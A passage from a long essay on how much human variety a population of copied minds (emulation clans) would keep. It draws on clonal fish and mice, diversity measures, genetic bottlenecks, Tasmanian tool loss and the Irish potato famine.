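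Animal experiments allow much closer control. The Amazon molly is an all-female fish whose young are clones of their mother and need no parental care, so researchers can separate them on the day they are born. In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) raised some alone from birth and others in groups for their first 7 or 28 days before separating them. When the fish were seven weeks old, the team filmed 94 of them four times each and measured how far they swam in five minutes. Lasting differences between individuals accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in distance, whether or not the fish had spent time in a group. The clones varied about as much as fish of a related species that reproduces sexually.

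The differences begin very early. Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, photographed 26 mollies every three seconds in daylight for ten weeks. On the first day of life, differences between individuals already accounted for 65% of the variation in hourly swimming speed, and they widened as the fish grew. Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026), in *Born This Way*, followed 107 fish for four weeks and exposed about half to the scent of a predator. The scent made the fish slower on average without making them more or less alike. Even though the mothers were clones too, which mother a fish had accounted for about 66% of the variation in swimming speed, but only 2% of the variation in time spent near a shelter.

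Inbred mice also become less alike when they share an enclosure. Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* annotates an experiment by Freund and colleagues (2013), who used radio tags and 20 antennas to track 40 genetically identical females for three months. The variance between mice in how widely they roamed was 22 times as high in the last quarter of the experiment as in the first. The mice that roamed most widely also grew more new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory.

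The factor of 22 exaggerates the change, because the score was a running total. If every mouse had kept the same roaming habits throughout, adding up four equal periods would have multiplied the variance by 16. To reach 22, the spread in the later periods must have been at least a quarter wider than in the first. *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice*, a later study of 38 mice, scored each period separately and still found that the differences grew. *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* (Körholz, Zocher and colleagues, 2018) compared 40 mice in an enclosure of this kind with 40 in standard cages and found that enrichment increased variation in only some traits.

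These animals and twins began life with the same genes and had learned nothing. Copies would begin with the same finished brain, so they would also share memories, skills and opinions. The early differences seen in the fish could not arise between copies, because every copy would inherit whatever had happened to the original before birth. Copies could still grow apart later, as the mice most clearly did. Two copies who live separately for a few decades should end up at least as alike as separated twins, so the twin figures are a reasonable upper limit for their differences. There is no comparable evidence about lives that last several centuries and follow completely different careers.

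### Variation between clans and within them

A population of clans can vary in two ways. The averages of the clans can differ from one another, and members can differ from their own clan's average. The two variances add up:

total variance = variance between clan averages + variance within clans

The writer Gwern Branwen simulated this for biological clones in *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*. The program draws a million originals from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and assumes that genes explain half of the variation in the trait. It multiplies each original's value by the square root of 0.5 to get a clan average, then scatters 100 clones around that average. The whole population has a standard deviation of 0.77, and Branwen concluded that a world of clones would be somewhat less diverse.

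That fall comes from a mistake in the code. Branwen set the scatter within each clan to 1 minus the square root of heritability, which is 0.29. It should be the square root of 1 minus heritability, which is 0.71. The variance between clans is 0.5. Adding 0.29 squared gives a total variance of 0.59 and a standard deviation of 0.77, while adding 0.71 squared gives 1 for both. The corrected simulation shows no loss of variation for a single trait.

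The program also miscalculates the clan averages. If genes explain half of the variation, the clones of somebody two standard deviations above average should average one standard deviation above it, because about half of her lead came from luck and circumstances. The program puts them at 1.41. This error affects the total of 0.88 that Branwen gets when he keeps only founders at least 0.35 standard deviations from the mean. With both corrections I get about 1.04, so mild selection for unusual founders would leave the population slightly more varied than ours.

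Emulations differ from clones because a copy also inherits the effects of the luck and circumstances that shaped its original. Copies of an exceptional surgeon start out as exceptional as the original, whereas clones would tend to be closer to the average. At first all the variation is between clans, and variation within a clan develops only through experience. The table uses a trait whose standard deviation in today's population is 1.

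| Population | Variance between clans | Variance within clans | Total standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branwen's clones, as programmed | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| Branwen's clones, with the scatter corrected | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| New copies of people chosen at random | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| New copies of the best 1,000 in a million | 0.07 | 0 | 0.26 |
| The same 1,000 clans after drifting as far as separated twins do in IQ | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.61 |

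The last two rows apply only to the trait that employers select for, and the last row assumes that clan averages don't change. The best thousand people in a million are so alike in that trait that four-fifths of the eventual variation would lie within clans. A worker could then differ more from another member of her clan than her clan's average differed from another clan's average. Employers who kept restarting workers from the best saved states would prevent this divergence and keep the population near the fourth row.

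Values might drift more easily than abilities. Branwen expects clones to be similar in intelligence and personality but to differ more in politics, which is less heritable. Copies would at least start with the same politics, and Shulman's resets are meant to keep them from diverging.

### Counting the people in a clan

Identical twins share their genes but are two people, so shared genes can't make a clan one person. The case for counting a clan as one person has to rest on shared memories and character. Hanson's emulations come close to this view, on which a billion copies of John would be one man in many places. They call the whole clan "John" and see the end of a spur (a short-lived copy) as a question of memory.

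Botanists face a similar choice when counting plants that spread by cloning. They call everything that grew from one seed a genet and each separate stem a ramet. Pando, an aspen in Utah, is a single genet with roughly 47,000 stems. A forester who wants timber counts the stems, and someone who wants to know how many genetically different trees a disease would have to overcome counts the genets. Both counts are correct, but the question is harder for minds because copied people have separate experiences and aspen stems have none. One John can be in pain while another is not. One can also keep a secret from another, so they can't literally be the same man, because he would both know the secret and not know it.

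The view that each copy is a separate person is easier to defend once the copies have had different experiences than while two spurs are still in exactly the same state. In a 2006 paper, *Quantity of Experience*, Bostrom argued that two brains in identical states have two experiences. If identical experiences merged into one, then in a universe large enough to contain every possible brain state, nobody could increase or reduce the total amount of pain, because the same pain would exist somewhere anyway. On this view, a thousand spurs with the same headache have a thousand headaches, though that doesn't settle whether a thousand identical pleasant hours are a thousand times as good as one. Bostrom also argued that the quantity of experience can be fractional, for example when a computer only partly duplicates its calculations.

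Bostrom was counting experiences, and one person has many of them. The philosopher Derek Parfit dealt more directly with persons in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He held that psychological connectedness and continuity are what matters in survival, not identity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering yesterday or still intending what one intended then, and continuity consists of overlapping chains of such links. If one person divided into two, each would have these links to her. They could not both be her, since they would not be each other, but on this view she would have lost nothing that matters in survival.

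Many philosophers lean towards something similar. Shulman cites a 2009 survey about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact replica elsewhere. More than a third of the academics surveyed accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies. He points out that the question covered only a person's successors, not copies that branch from a common source, as spurs do.

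Parfit discussed a similar relation. He described sleeping pills that leave a person awake for an hour but erase the memory of the last half hour. During that half hour, the person is continuous with her past self but not with whoever wakes up the next morning, yet few people who take such a pill think they are about to die. An hour-long spur is in much the same position if its clan restarts from the saved state. A copy that had spent ten years building friendships and skills would lose far more.

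This suggests that the number of people in a clan rises as its members diverge. One way to count them would be to treat copies as separate people once they have lived apart for a set time, say ten years. Each long-lived line would then be one person, together with its spurs. Any threshold is arbitrary, and for fast minds the count would jump abruptly. A thousand copies who started work on Monday morning at a thousand times human speed would count as one person until Friday and as a thousand from then on.

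A gradual count avoids the jump. Suppose that the average similarity between two copies is *s*, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. A natural formula for a clan of *n* copies is:

number of people = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × s)

The formula gives one person when *s* is 1 and *n* people when *s* is 0. For a billion copies with a similarity of 0.7, a figure borrowed from the IQs of separated twins, it gives only 1.4 people. Even a similarity of 0.01 gives just 100. The formula is a reasonable way to measure variety but a poor way to count people, including ordinary humans. If any two strangers had a similarity of 0.1, all eight billion of us would count as ten people.

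The rules give very different totals for a trillion minds in 1,000 clans of a billion each, with one long-lived line for every thousand minds.

| What counts as one person | People per clan | People in total |
|---|---|---|
| A whole clan | 1 | 1,000 |
| Copies weighted by similarity, at 0.7 | 1.4 | About 1,400 |
| A line with at least ten years of separate experience | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Each running mind | 1 billion | 1 trillion |

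If Bostrom is correct that each running mind has its own experiences, the highest total is the right one for questions about suffering. The count of lines better measures how much would be lost if someone destroyed part of a clan but kept its saved states. Neither count is enough to decide how many votes a clan should have.

All four totals are for a single moment. A computer that runs a worker at a thousand times human speed, as a series of spurs that each last one subjective hour, starts and ends 24,000 copies in a calendar day. Those are 24,000 short lives if each copy is a person, but they are closer to 24,000 hours that one person will not remember if what matters is the line the copies branch from.

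## How much human variety a few originals can carry

Every member of a clan is copied from the same person, so most of the variety in a population of copies must come from its originals. According to *Reason*, Hanson thinks a few originals would supply all the variation in values and productivity that the emulation economy needs. Even if he is right, the loss of variety could be large, because an economy might need far less variety than humanity now has.

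### The effective number of originals

Counting clans overstates variety when a few clans are much bigger than the rest. In the earlier example of 1,000 clans whose sizes follow Zipf's law, the largest has 13.4% of the population and the smallest 500 together have 9%.

The effective number of originals corrects for this. It is the number of equally large clans that would be as diverse as the actual unequal ones:

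effective number = 1 ÷ (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Here p₁ is the largest clan's share of the population, p₂ is the next largest clan's, and so on. The square of a clan's share is the chance that two people picked at random both belong to it, so the sum of the squares is the chance that they belong to the same clan. In the 1,000-clan example, that chance is 2.9%, or one in 34. It would be the same in a population of 34 equal clans, so the effective number is 34.

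Ecologists use the same formula to compare communities of species. As *Distance-Based Functional Diversity Measures and Their Decomposition* explains, the formula belongs to a family called Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare species. Squaring the shares gives rare species almost no weight. The Shannon version weights each species by its share and equals *e* raised to the power −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …). The simplest Hill number just counts the species.

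| Measure | Weight given to small clans | 1,000-clan example | Same example without its largest clan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of clans | Same as large clans | 1,000 | 999 |
| Shannon measure | In proportion to their size | 180 | 254 |
| Effective number | Very little | 34 | 65 |

The last column shows a weakness of the two lower measures. If the largest clan died out, one original and 134 billion of the trillion minds would be gone, yet both measures would rise because the remaining clans are more equal in size. These measures describe how mixed a population is but are a poor guide to whether losing part of it would matter.

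Adding small clans raises the effective number very slowly. If every person alive founded a clan and the sizes still followed Zipf's law, the effective number would rise only from 34 to 332, though the Shannon measure would reach about 1.6 million. Making the largest clans smaller has a much larger effect, since 1,000 clans of equal size would have an effective number of 1,000.

All these measures treat any two clans as equally different. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* separates disparity, which is how unlike the types are, from the number of types and the evenness of their shares. A thousand clans copied from tax lawyers and a thousand copied from people in a thousand occupations could have the same effective number, so telling them apart requires comparing the originals themselves.

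### Genes as a benchmark

Geneticists have worked out how much variety survives when a population descends from a few founders. Their results are a useful benchmark for copy clans, even though genes would play no part in how clans reproduce because a copy inherits a whole brain model.

One of their main measures is heterozygosity, the chance that two copies of a gene picked at random from a population are different versions. Each person carries two copies of most genes, so *N* founders carry 2*N*. Suppose the founders are a random sample of humanity and contribute equally to a later population. Two gene copies picked from that population have a 1 in 2*N* chance of tracing back to the same founder copy, in which case they match. Otherwise they differ as often as two copies picked from humanity at large. Therefore:

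share of heterozygosity kept = 1 − 1 ÷ 2*N*

One founder keeps half, 34 keep 98.5% and 1,000 keep 99.95%. For unequal clans, the effective number replaces *N*, so the 1,000-clan example would keep 98.5%.

Animal breeders use the same formula for the effective number. *Pedigree-based analyses of changes in genetic variability in three major swine breeds* applies it to pig herds, with each founder's genetic contribution in place of a clan's share. It warns that this number can stay constant over the generations and so may be a poor guide to the remaining diversity. A sow passes only half of her genes to each piglet, and some founder genes disappear by chance in every generation. Copying an emulation passes on everything, so a population of clans would lose diversity once, at its founding, and would lose more only if some clans died out or outgrew the others.

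Heterozygosity mostly reflects common gene versions, but rare ones are much easier to lose. If a version makes up 0.1% of the copies of a gene, about 16 million people carry it, but the chance that 1,000 random people all lack it is 13.5% (0.999 to the power 2,000).

| Frequency of the gene version | Chance that 1,000 random people all lack it | Chance that 34 random people all lack it |
|---|---|---|
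| 10% | Practically zero | 0.08% |
| 1% | Practically zero | 50% |
| 0.1% | 13.5% | 93% |
| 0.01% | 82% | 99% |

The middle column applies to the 1,000-clan example, which has 1,000 originals. A rare version would probably survive there, but most likely in a small clan that few people would ever meet. The right-hand column describes a world with only 34 originals. Both columns assume that the founders are chosen at random. Founders who came mostly from a few countries would lack more of the versions found elsewhere.

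These figures also cover only individual genes, not combinations of them. Sex reshuffles genes, so a couple could have about 70 trillion genetically different children even if their chromosomes never exchanged segments. Copying keeps each original's combination intact, so a thousand clans would contain only a thousand combinations, however large the clans grew.

### Bottlenecks in humans and horses

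Our ancestors may have passed through a population about as small as Hanson's thousand. In *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* (2023), Hu, Hao and colleagues analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people with a new method called FitCoal. They concluded that our ancestors numbered about 1,280 breeding individuals between 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. ScienceBlog's *Early ancestral bottleneck could've spelled the end for modern humans* puts the resulting loss at about 66% of current genetic diversity.

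A loss that large requires a long bottleneck. By the formula above, a population of 1,280 people loses 0.04% of its heterozygosity in a single generation. At 24 years per generation, 117,000 years is nearly 4,900 generations, and repeating that loss each generation would leave about 15% of the original heterozygosity, not counting new mutations. A one-time founding event of the same size would remove almost none.

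Other geneticists doubt that the bottleneck happened. FitCoal works from a tally of how many gene variants appear once in a sample, how many appear twice, and so on. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, pointed out that very different population histories can produce nearly the same tally. They used a program called mushi to construct one such history, with only a mild decline, and simulated genetic data from it. Two other programs recovered roughly the right history, but FitCoal inferred a sharp bottleneck that was not there.

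They also found it odd that Hu's team saw the bottleneck in African populations but not elsewhere. African and non-African populations separated less than 100,000 years ago, so all of them should show it. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans*, found that the bottleneck model fits the data worse than a similar model without one.

Members of the original team replied in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which compared FitCoal and mushi with the average of ten billion simulations. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), FitCoal matched the benchmark in 194 of 215 categories, while mushi was off by about two orders of magnitude. FitCoal also recovered a bottleneck from data simulated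 with one, but mushi did not. The team now reports no significant difference between African and non-African populations.

If mushi is that inaccurate, the test by Deng's team is less convincing. But a method that reliably detects real bottlenecks may still detect false ones, so the reply doesn't settle the matter. The fossils are ambiguous too. The anthropologist Chris Stringer, who reviewed the 2023 paper, notes in the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash* that several sites have evidence of people during the supposed crash. He says there may have been no bottleneck, or only a local one.

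Even if the bottleneck was real, our ancestors had over 800,000 years afterward for mutation to produce new gene versions and sex to combine them. If every mind is copied exactly and the era lasts only a year or two, the population has no comparable way to recover lost variety.

The recovery of Przewalski's horse, the wild horse of central Asia, is better documented. *Endangered Przewalski's Horse, Equus przewalskii, Cloned from Historically Cryopreserved Cells* (Novak, Ryder and colleagues, 2025) traces the whole living population to 12 wild horses captured between 1898 and 1947. *The genome of Przewalski's horse (Equus ferus przewalskii)* adds several domestic horses to the ancestry. Zoos have bred more than 8,000 horses over nearly 20 generations and returned some to the wild.

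Twelve founders who contributed equally would keep 95.8% of heterozygosity, but managed populations of the horses have kept only 78% to 83%, about as much as two or three equal founders would. These percentages come from the horses' mean kinship, the average chance that gene copies from two horses trace back to the same founder copy, which Novak and colleagues put between 0.166 and 0.218 in different populations. Today's black-footed ferrets descend from seven founders, according to *Towards Practical Conservation Cloning*. Seven equal founders would have started with 93%.

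Breeders caused part of the horses' loss of genetic variety by keeping the founders' descendants in separate lines for decades and, until 2004, trying to breed out domestic ancestry. Horses with domestic ancestors also carried genes from the wild founders, so this policy removed wild genes too. One such stallion, Kuporovitch, bred in only 4 of his 21 possible seasons, and 61 of the 8,316 foals born between 1978 and 2023 descended from him.

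Some of his cells, though, had been frozen in 1980. Forty years later, Novak's team began transferring cloned embryos into domestic mares. Eleven embryos led to seven pregnancies and two healthy foals, born in 2020 and 2023. When the team planned the first clone, he was much less related to the North American population than its average member was, with a mean kinship of 0.093 compared with 0.218. His descendants should therefore restore some of the genetic variation that breeders lost.

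A stored brain scan would be much easier to revive than a frozen cell. A world of 1,000 clans could therefore have far more variety among its stored scans than among its working copies, provided someone had scanned the people no employer wanted.

### Abilities and temperaments

Most psychological traits vary by degree, so variance is a more natural measure of them than heterozygosity. If employers chose originals at random, a sample of *N* people would on average keep 1 − 1/*N* of a trait's variance, which is 97% for 34 people and 99.9% for 1,000. The sample would still lack the extremes, since the highest of 34 people would be about 2.1 standard deviations above average, compared with 6.4 for the highest of eight billion. In *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, Branwen expects a clonal world to extend the range of human traits only if it starts with millions of people.

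Employers would not choose at random. Suppose they copy only people more than three standard deviations above average in some ability, about one person in 740. Those people have only 7% of the usual variance in that ability, because nearly all of them sit just above the cut-off. Other traits lose variance only to the extent that they go together with the selected ability. If *r* is the correlation:

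share of variance kept = 1 − 0.93 × *r*²

| Correlation with the selected ability | Variance kept | Founders' average, in standard deviations above today's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the ability itself) | 7% | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 54% | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 77% | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 92% | 1.0 |
| 0 | 100% | 0 |

Most traits correlate only weakly with productivity, so selecting founders for it would remove little of the variance in those traits, but it could make people at one end of the range much rarer. Suppose sociability correlates at 0.3 with the selected ability. The founders keep 92% of the variance in sociability, but they are also more sociable on average. A thousand random people today would include about 23 who are more than two standard deviations less sociable than today's average, while a thousand founders would include about one.

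Employers will usually want several qualities at once, and the variety left among the founders depends on how employers combine them. If an employer adds up scores on ten unrelated abilities and takes people more than three standard deviations above average on the total, each ability correlates at 0.32 with the total and keeps 91% of its variance among those chosen. This is because founders can be weak in one ability if they are strong in another.

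Setting a minimum for each ability is much more severe. If candidates must be at least one standard deviation above average in five unrelated abilities, one person in 10,000 qualifies, or about 800,000 worldwide, and each ability keeps only 20% of its variance. With ten such minimums, about 80 people would qualify. Real abilities tend to be correlated, so more people would qualify than these figures imply. If employers used a total score instead, each ability would lose more variance than if abilities were unrelated, because it would correlate more strongly with the total.

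Different jobs call for different abilities, though, and this can increase variety. Suppose mathematicians make up one-twentieth of the population and are copied from people more than three standard deviations above average in mathematics, while every other job selects for something unrelated. The variance in mathematical ability would then be 1.47 times what it is today, because a twentieth of the population would have talent that is now very rare. An economy with many specialised jobs could therefore contain a wider spread of skills than ours.

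A population copied from a few people could not vary in the qualities that every job requires. All the originals would have agreed to be copied, and most would accept that many of their copies will last an hour. A population of brilliant mathematicians and comedians might include almost nobody who finds that arrangement horrifying, as many people now do. If Caplan is right that employers would insist on docility, they would also remove most of the variation in docility.

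Some kinds of human life would be missing altogether. Newborns and people with severe intellectual disabilities would not be copied, because nobody would hire them. There might be no children, although the copies would remember being children.

Unusual minds are as easy to lose as rare gene versions. If one person in 10,000 has a particular way of thinking, a random group of 1,000 has a 90% chance of including nobody like that. Such minds might also be hard to replace because of what geneticists call emergenesis, which Branwen discusses. Some traits may depend on an entire combination of genes, so that a person who lacks even one part shows nothing of the trait. Identical twins, for example, have very similar faces and voices, while ordinary siblings can differ a great deal. Branwen suggests that leadership and genius may work this way, which could explain why the children of outstanding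 people are often highly competent but rarely outstanding themselves.

If so, copying is the only dependable way to preserve such a person, and a clan would keep the combination intact for as long as the clan lasted. But new combinations come from ordinary births, so a population that relied entirely on copying would keep the geniuses it started with and get no more by chance.

### Languages and traditions

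People speak about 7,000 languages today. A thousand originals who each grew up with a different language would cover a seventh of them. Real originals would cover far fewer, because employers would recruit them from the top of careers in which people from many countries already work together, often in English. Many would have left home young to get there.

A random choice would also miss most small peoples. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) covers four herding peoples in northern Kenya, including the Turkana, who number about a million, and the Rendille, who number about 60,000. If 1,000 people were picked at random from the whole world, the chance of including at least one Turkana would be about 12%, and the chance of including at least one Rendille would be less than 1%.

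Handley and Mathew asked 759 Turkana, Rendille, Samburu and Borana about 49 social norms, on matters such as cattle raiding, punishment and family life. From the answers they calculated F_ST, the share of variation that lies between groups rather than within them. It is 0 if the groups have the same mix of answers, and 1 if everyone within a group agrees and no two groups give the same answer. Between pairs of these peoples it ranged from 0.087 to 0.215. Genetic differences between neighbouring peoples are much smaller. Across 27 adjacent ethnic groups in one province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the largest genetic F_ST was 0.002.

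Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope*, compared cultural and genetic differences between neighbouring groups, using a survey of attitudes and beliefs in many countries for the cultural data. They too found that culture varies between groups far more than genes do. In a passage quoted in Cognition and Culture's *The cultural group selection hypothesis*, they say their cultural figures are probably underestimates.

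If all the originals came from one group in a pair, they would keep roughly 1 − F_ST of the pair's variation. That is 99.8% for genes, using the Congolese figure, and between 79% and 91% for norms, using the Kenyan ones. Where the originals come from therefore matters far more for culture than for genes. Still, most disagreement about these norms is within groups, so a few Turkana would hold much of the range of opinion found among their neighbours.

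Surveys of this kind work for questions that people within a group answer differently, but they reveal little about what all its members share. If every Rendille spoke Kirendille and no Samburu did, the F_ST for language would be 1, and leaving the Rendille out of the originals would lose their language.

Much of a culture also exists only in relations between people. Turkana must marry outside their kin group, and a warrior who shows cowardice in a cattle raid faces beatings and fines from men of his own age. Handley and Mathew point out that a person cannot adopt another people's norm alone, because he would be punished for breaking the local one. A billion copies of one Turkana man would remember all these rules, but they would belong to the same kin group, so the rules would forbid them to marry one another.

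People practise a culture when they live by its rules, argue about them, change them and teach them to newcomers. An archive of grammars, recordings and films stops changing once the archivist closes it. An emulated elder would be a far better archive, since she could answer questions no ethnographer thought to ask. But she would have nobody to argue with who had grown up under the same rules, and in an economy that copies trained adults there might be no children for her to teach.

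New traditions would replace some of what disappeared, though they would not bring back Kirendille. Branwen expects large clans of biological clones to develop their own jokes, rituals, cuisines and eventually private languages, while still speaking a common language with outsiders. Emulated clans, whose members share even more, could do the same, and a billion fast minds might invent more customs in a year than a village does in a century.

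Preserving an existing culture in practice would mean scanning whole communities. The running costs would then be small. At the $100 a year assumed earlier for one mind at normal speed, 60,000 people would cost $6 million a year. Running them at a thousandth of that speed would cut the cost to $6,000 a year, but they would experience Hanson's whole two-year era as less than a day. A community run at normal speed would keep its language and marriage rules in use, but in a population of a trillion, the effective number of originals would still be 34.

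## What uniformity does to invention and to resistance to shocks

An employer who kept copying the best worker would notice nothing wrong until the work needed an idea that none of the copies was likely to have, or until something went wrong with all of them at once. A larger clan would not remove either danger if its members thought alike and had the same weaknesses.

### New ideas from other people's knowledge

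In *Paradox of Diversity in the Collective Brain*, Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues describe a society as a "collective brain" in which new ideas come from lucky mistakes, small improvements and, above all, new combinations of things that different people already know. They argue that the rate of invention depends on how many people are in contact, how accurately they pass on knowledge, and how much their knowledge differs. On this account, a population of copied geniuses would not necessarily be the most inventive in history, as it would be if a few gifted individuals were responsible for most inventions.

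Emulations would far outnumber us. They would also pass on knowledge far more accurately, because copies need no teaching. But Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think that differences in knowledge have the most potential to drive further invention, and that accurate transmission can reduce those differences.

They also explain the drawback of differences between people. In their model, each person can learn only a fixed amount. A specialist learns one subject in depth, while a generalist learns a little about many. Specialists know more about their subjects but have less in common, so they find it harder to work together. A larger population can support more specialisation. A small town needs a general physician, while New York has enough patients for a doctor who treats only one part of the kidney.

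A clan could have the advantages of specialisation with less difficulty in coordination. It could train one copy in each speciality, and the specialists would still share a language, a childhood and a way of explaining things. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg made a similar suggestion about biological clones in *Experimental Genetics and Human Evolution* (1966). He speculated that genetically identical people might understand one another unusually well, as twins seem to, and that this could help surgical teams or pairs of astronauts. Relations between clans might be harder. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe an experiment in which small laboratory "firms" each developed a private vocabulary and performed worse after merging because their vocabularies differed. Clans with private languages would have the same problem.

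The collective-brain account concerns differences in beliefs, skills and habits. Copies can acquire many of these through separate training, so a clan of a billion need not run short of expertise. The risk is losing differences that training doesn't produce. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that teams were more creative when their members differed in personality, values and attitudes, while differences in nationality, race and ethnicity had either no relationship with creativity or a negative one. Copies of one person would probably remain alike in personality however varied their careers.

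The rest of the evidence is mixed. American scientific innovation declined after a 1924 law restricted immigration from southern and eastern Europe, and teams with varied degrees and occupations tend to be more innovative. But cities with more ethnic and linguistic variety have more social tension, and in a geopolitical forecasting contest, diversity helped large teams and harmed small ones. Many of these results are correlations, and studies of successful papers and patents leave out the collaborations that failed. None of this research shows how many originals an inventive economy would need.

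A thousand originals can form 499,500 pairs. A population of a trillion copies would have about two million minds for each pair, so copies of every pair could meet on the first day. After that, anything new would have to come from what the copies had learned since they were made.

### The skills that Tasmania lost

Small populations can lose knowledge as well as fail to add to it. The best-known example is Tasmania, which people reached on foot about 34,000 years ago and which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) describes the loss of tools that followed. One site on the island had three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago, bone tools had disappeared. When Europeans arrived, the islanders' toolkit contained about 24 items.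 Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and barbed spears.

Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012) quotes an estimate of about 4,000 Tasmanians in the 18th century. Henrich argues that the group was too small to maintain difficult skills. In his model, each generation tries to imitate its most skilled member. Most learners fall short, but a few do better than their teacher through luck or experiment, and the next generation imitates the best of those. If *N* is the number of learners:

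change in average skill = −α + β × (0.577 + ln *N*)

Here α is how far the most common result falls short of the teacher's skill, and β measures how widely the results vary. A skill improves when there are enough learners for one of them to surpass the teacher. Maintaining it takes about 620 learners if α is seven times β, and about 12,400 if α is ten times β. A population of 4,000 would therefore keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one, even if everybody copied the best example. *Model 9*, a tutorial on simulating Henrich's model, adds that small populations are also more likely to lose traits by chance.

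Critics reply that the model links population size to skill only under implausible conditions, and that its predictions conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic evidence. The assumption that everyone can find and imitate the best performer is questionable, since many people learn mainly from their parents. Some of the Tasmanian losses are also uncertain. Henrich mentions a suggestion that the fish bones at one important site came from the stomachs of seals, so the islanders may never have fished. He answers that his argument does not depend on fishing, and that it would be just as puzzling if people on a cool coast had never developed it.

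The climate might explain part of the change, because people probably used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing, which they needed less of once the ice age ended. But Tasmania was still cool, and its people wore loose wallaby skins while their neighbours in southern Australia had snug possum-skin cloaks. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues report correlations and experiments that support a link between population and skill, but also later work suggesting that the benefit levels off or even reverses as groups grow. Tasmania is therefore weak evidence for any particular minimum population.

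Emulations would avoid this kind of loss for skills they already had. A new copy has the master's brain, so it doesn't have to imitate the master's movements, and α in Henrich's formula would be zero. A skill could go unused for a century and still survive if someone kept a saved state and a computer that could run it.

New skills would be harder to share because, as Hanson objected to Shulman, copies can't easily merge what they learn. If a thousand copies of an engineer each spent five years at a different factory, they would have to teach one another, and like us they would pass on only part of what they knew. An employer could instead replace them all with copies of the best one, but would then lose what the other 999 had learned. Doing this too often would leave the employer with a uniform workforce and without most of what its workers had discovered.

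### How much a million similar attempts are worth

Suppose a clan sets a million separately trained copies to work on the same problem, and their results vary as much as the IQs of separated twins do. The standard deviation would be about 0.55 times what it is among unrelated people. If the results followed a bell curve, the best of the million would be about 2.7 ordinary standard deviations above the clan's average. The best of about 150 unrelated people would be as far above their own average.

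The clan's best member could still outperform the best of the unrelated people if the clan's average were high enough. If its founder were three standard deviations above the human average, its best copy would be about 5.7 above it, compared with 4.9 for the best of a million unrelated people. Copying an exceptional person is a good way to get more of an ability that employers can already recognise and measure, but it works poorly when nobody knows which ability the problem requires. If the solution depends on a way of thinking that none of the originals has, more copies may not help.

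Long before anyone wrote about clans of emulations, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane argued in the Ciba Foundation's *Man and His Future* (1963) that cloning people of proven ability might greatly increase what humans could achieve. He wrote that exceptional people often have unhappy childhoods because their parents and teachers try to make them conform. He suggested that a great mathematician or painter could spend the years after 55 educating his or her own clones and spare them some of that frustration.

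Haldane also expected people to make every possible mistake first, including cloning the wrong people. Given good conditions, clones of the poet Arthur Rimbaud might have shown no interest in poetry and become "second-rate empire builders". An emulation of Rimbaud would avoid this risk because it would already be a poet. But Rimbaud stopped writing poetry at about 20. Copies made from a scan at 18 might soon stop too, and a publisher who wanted more poems would have to keep starting new copies from the same scan.

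### When every copy has the same flaw

Suppose every clan has a 1% chance of a flaw that disables all its members, and that flaws in different clans are unrelated. On average, the population loses 1% of its members, whether it has one clan or a million. Concentration changes how far the actual loss is likely to be from that average:

standard deviation of the loss = √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ effective number of originals)

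| Population | Average loss | Standard deviation, in percentage points | Chance of losing more than a tenth of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clan | 1% | 9.9 | 1% |
| The 1,000-clan example, with an effective number of 34 | 1% | 1.7 | About 1% |
| 1,000 equal clans | 1% | 0.3 | Practically zero |
| 1 million equal clans | 1% | 0.01 | Practically zero |

The population in the 1,000-clan example is about as likely as a single-clan population to lose more than a tenth of its people, because its largest clan alone makes up 13.4% of it.

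The damage could be disproportionately large for the share of minds lost. If a thousand occupations each relied on a different single clan, about ten would lose their entire workforce, and the chance that every occupation survived would be about one in 23,000. With three equal clans in each, about 30 occupations would lose at least a third of their workers, but the chance that any occupation lost everyone would be only about one in a thousand. The first few rival clans provide most of the protection, but a power grid that suddenly loses a third of its operators may still fail completely.

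Flaws in different clans might well be related, because employers would select all the founders for similar qualities, and the same few companies might scan them and run them on the same software. If the correlation between flaws in any two clans were 0.1, the standard deviation for 1,000 equal clans would rise from 0.3 to 3.2 percentage points. Adding more clans could never bring it below 3.1.

### What happened to clonal crops

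Farmers grow potatoes from pieces of tuber, so all the plants of one variety are clones. By the 1840s, about three million people in Ireland depended mainly on potatoes, many of them on a variety called the Lumper. Blight, a disease caused by the water mould *Phytophthora infestans*, arrived in 1845 and destroyed a third to a half of that year's crop and most of the next. About a million people died and at least another million emigrated. Ireland's population fell from 8.2 million in 1841 to 6.6 million in 1851.

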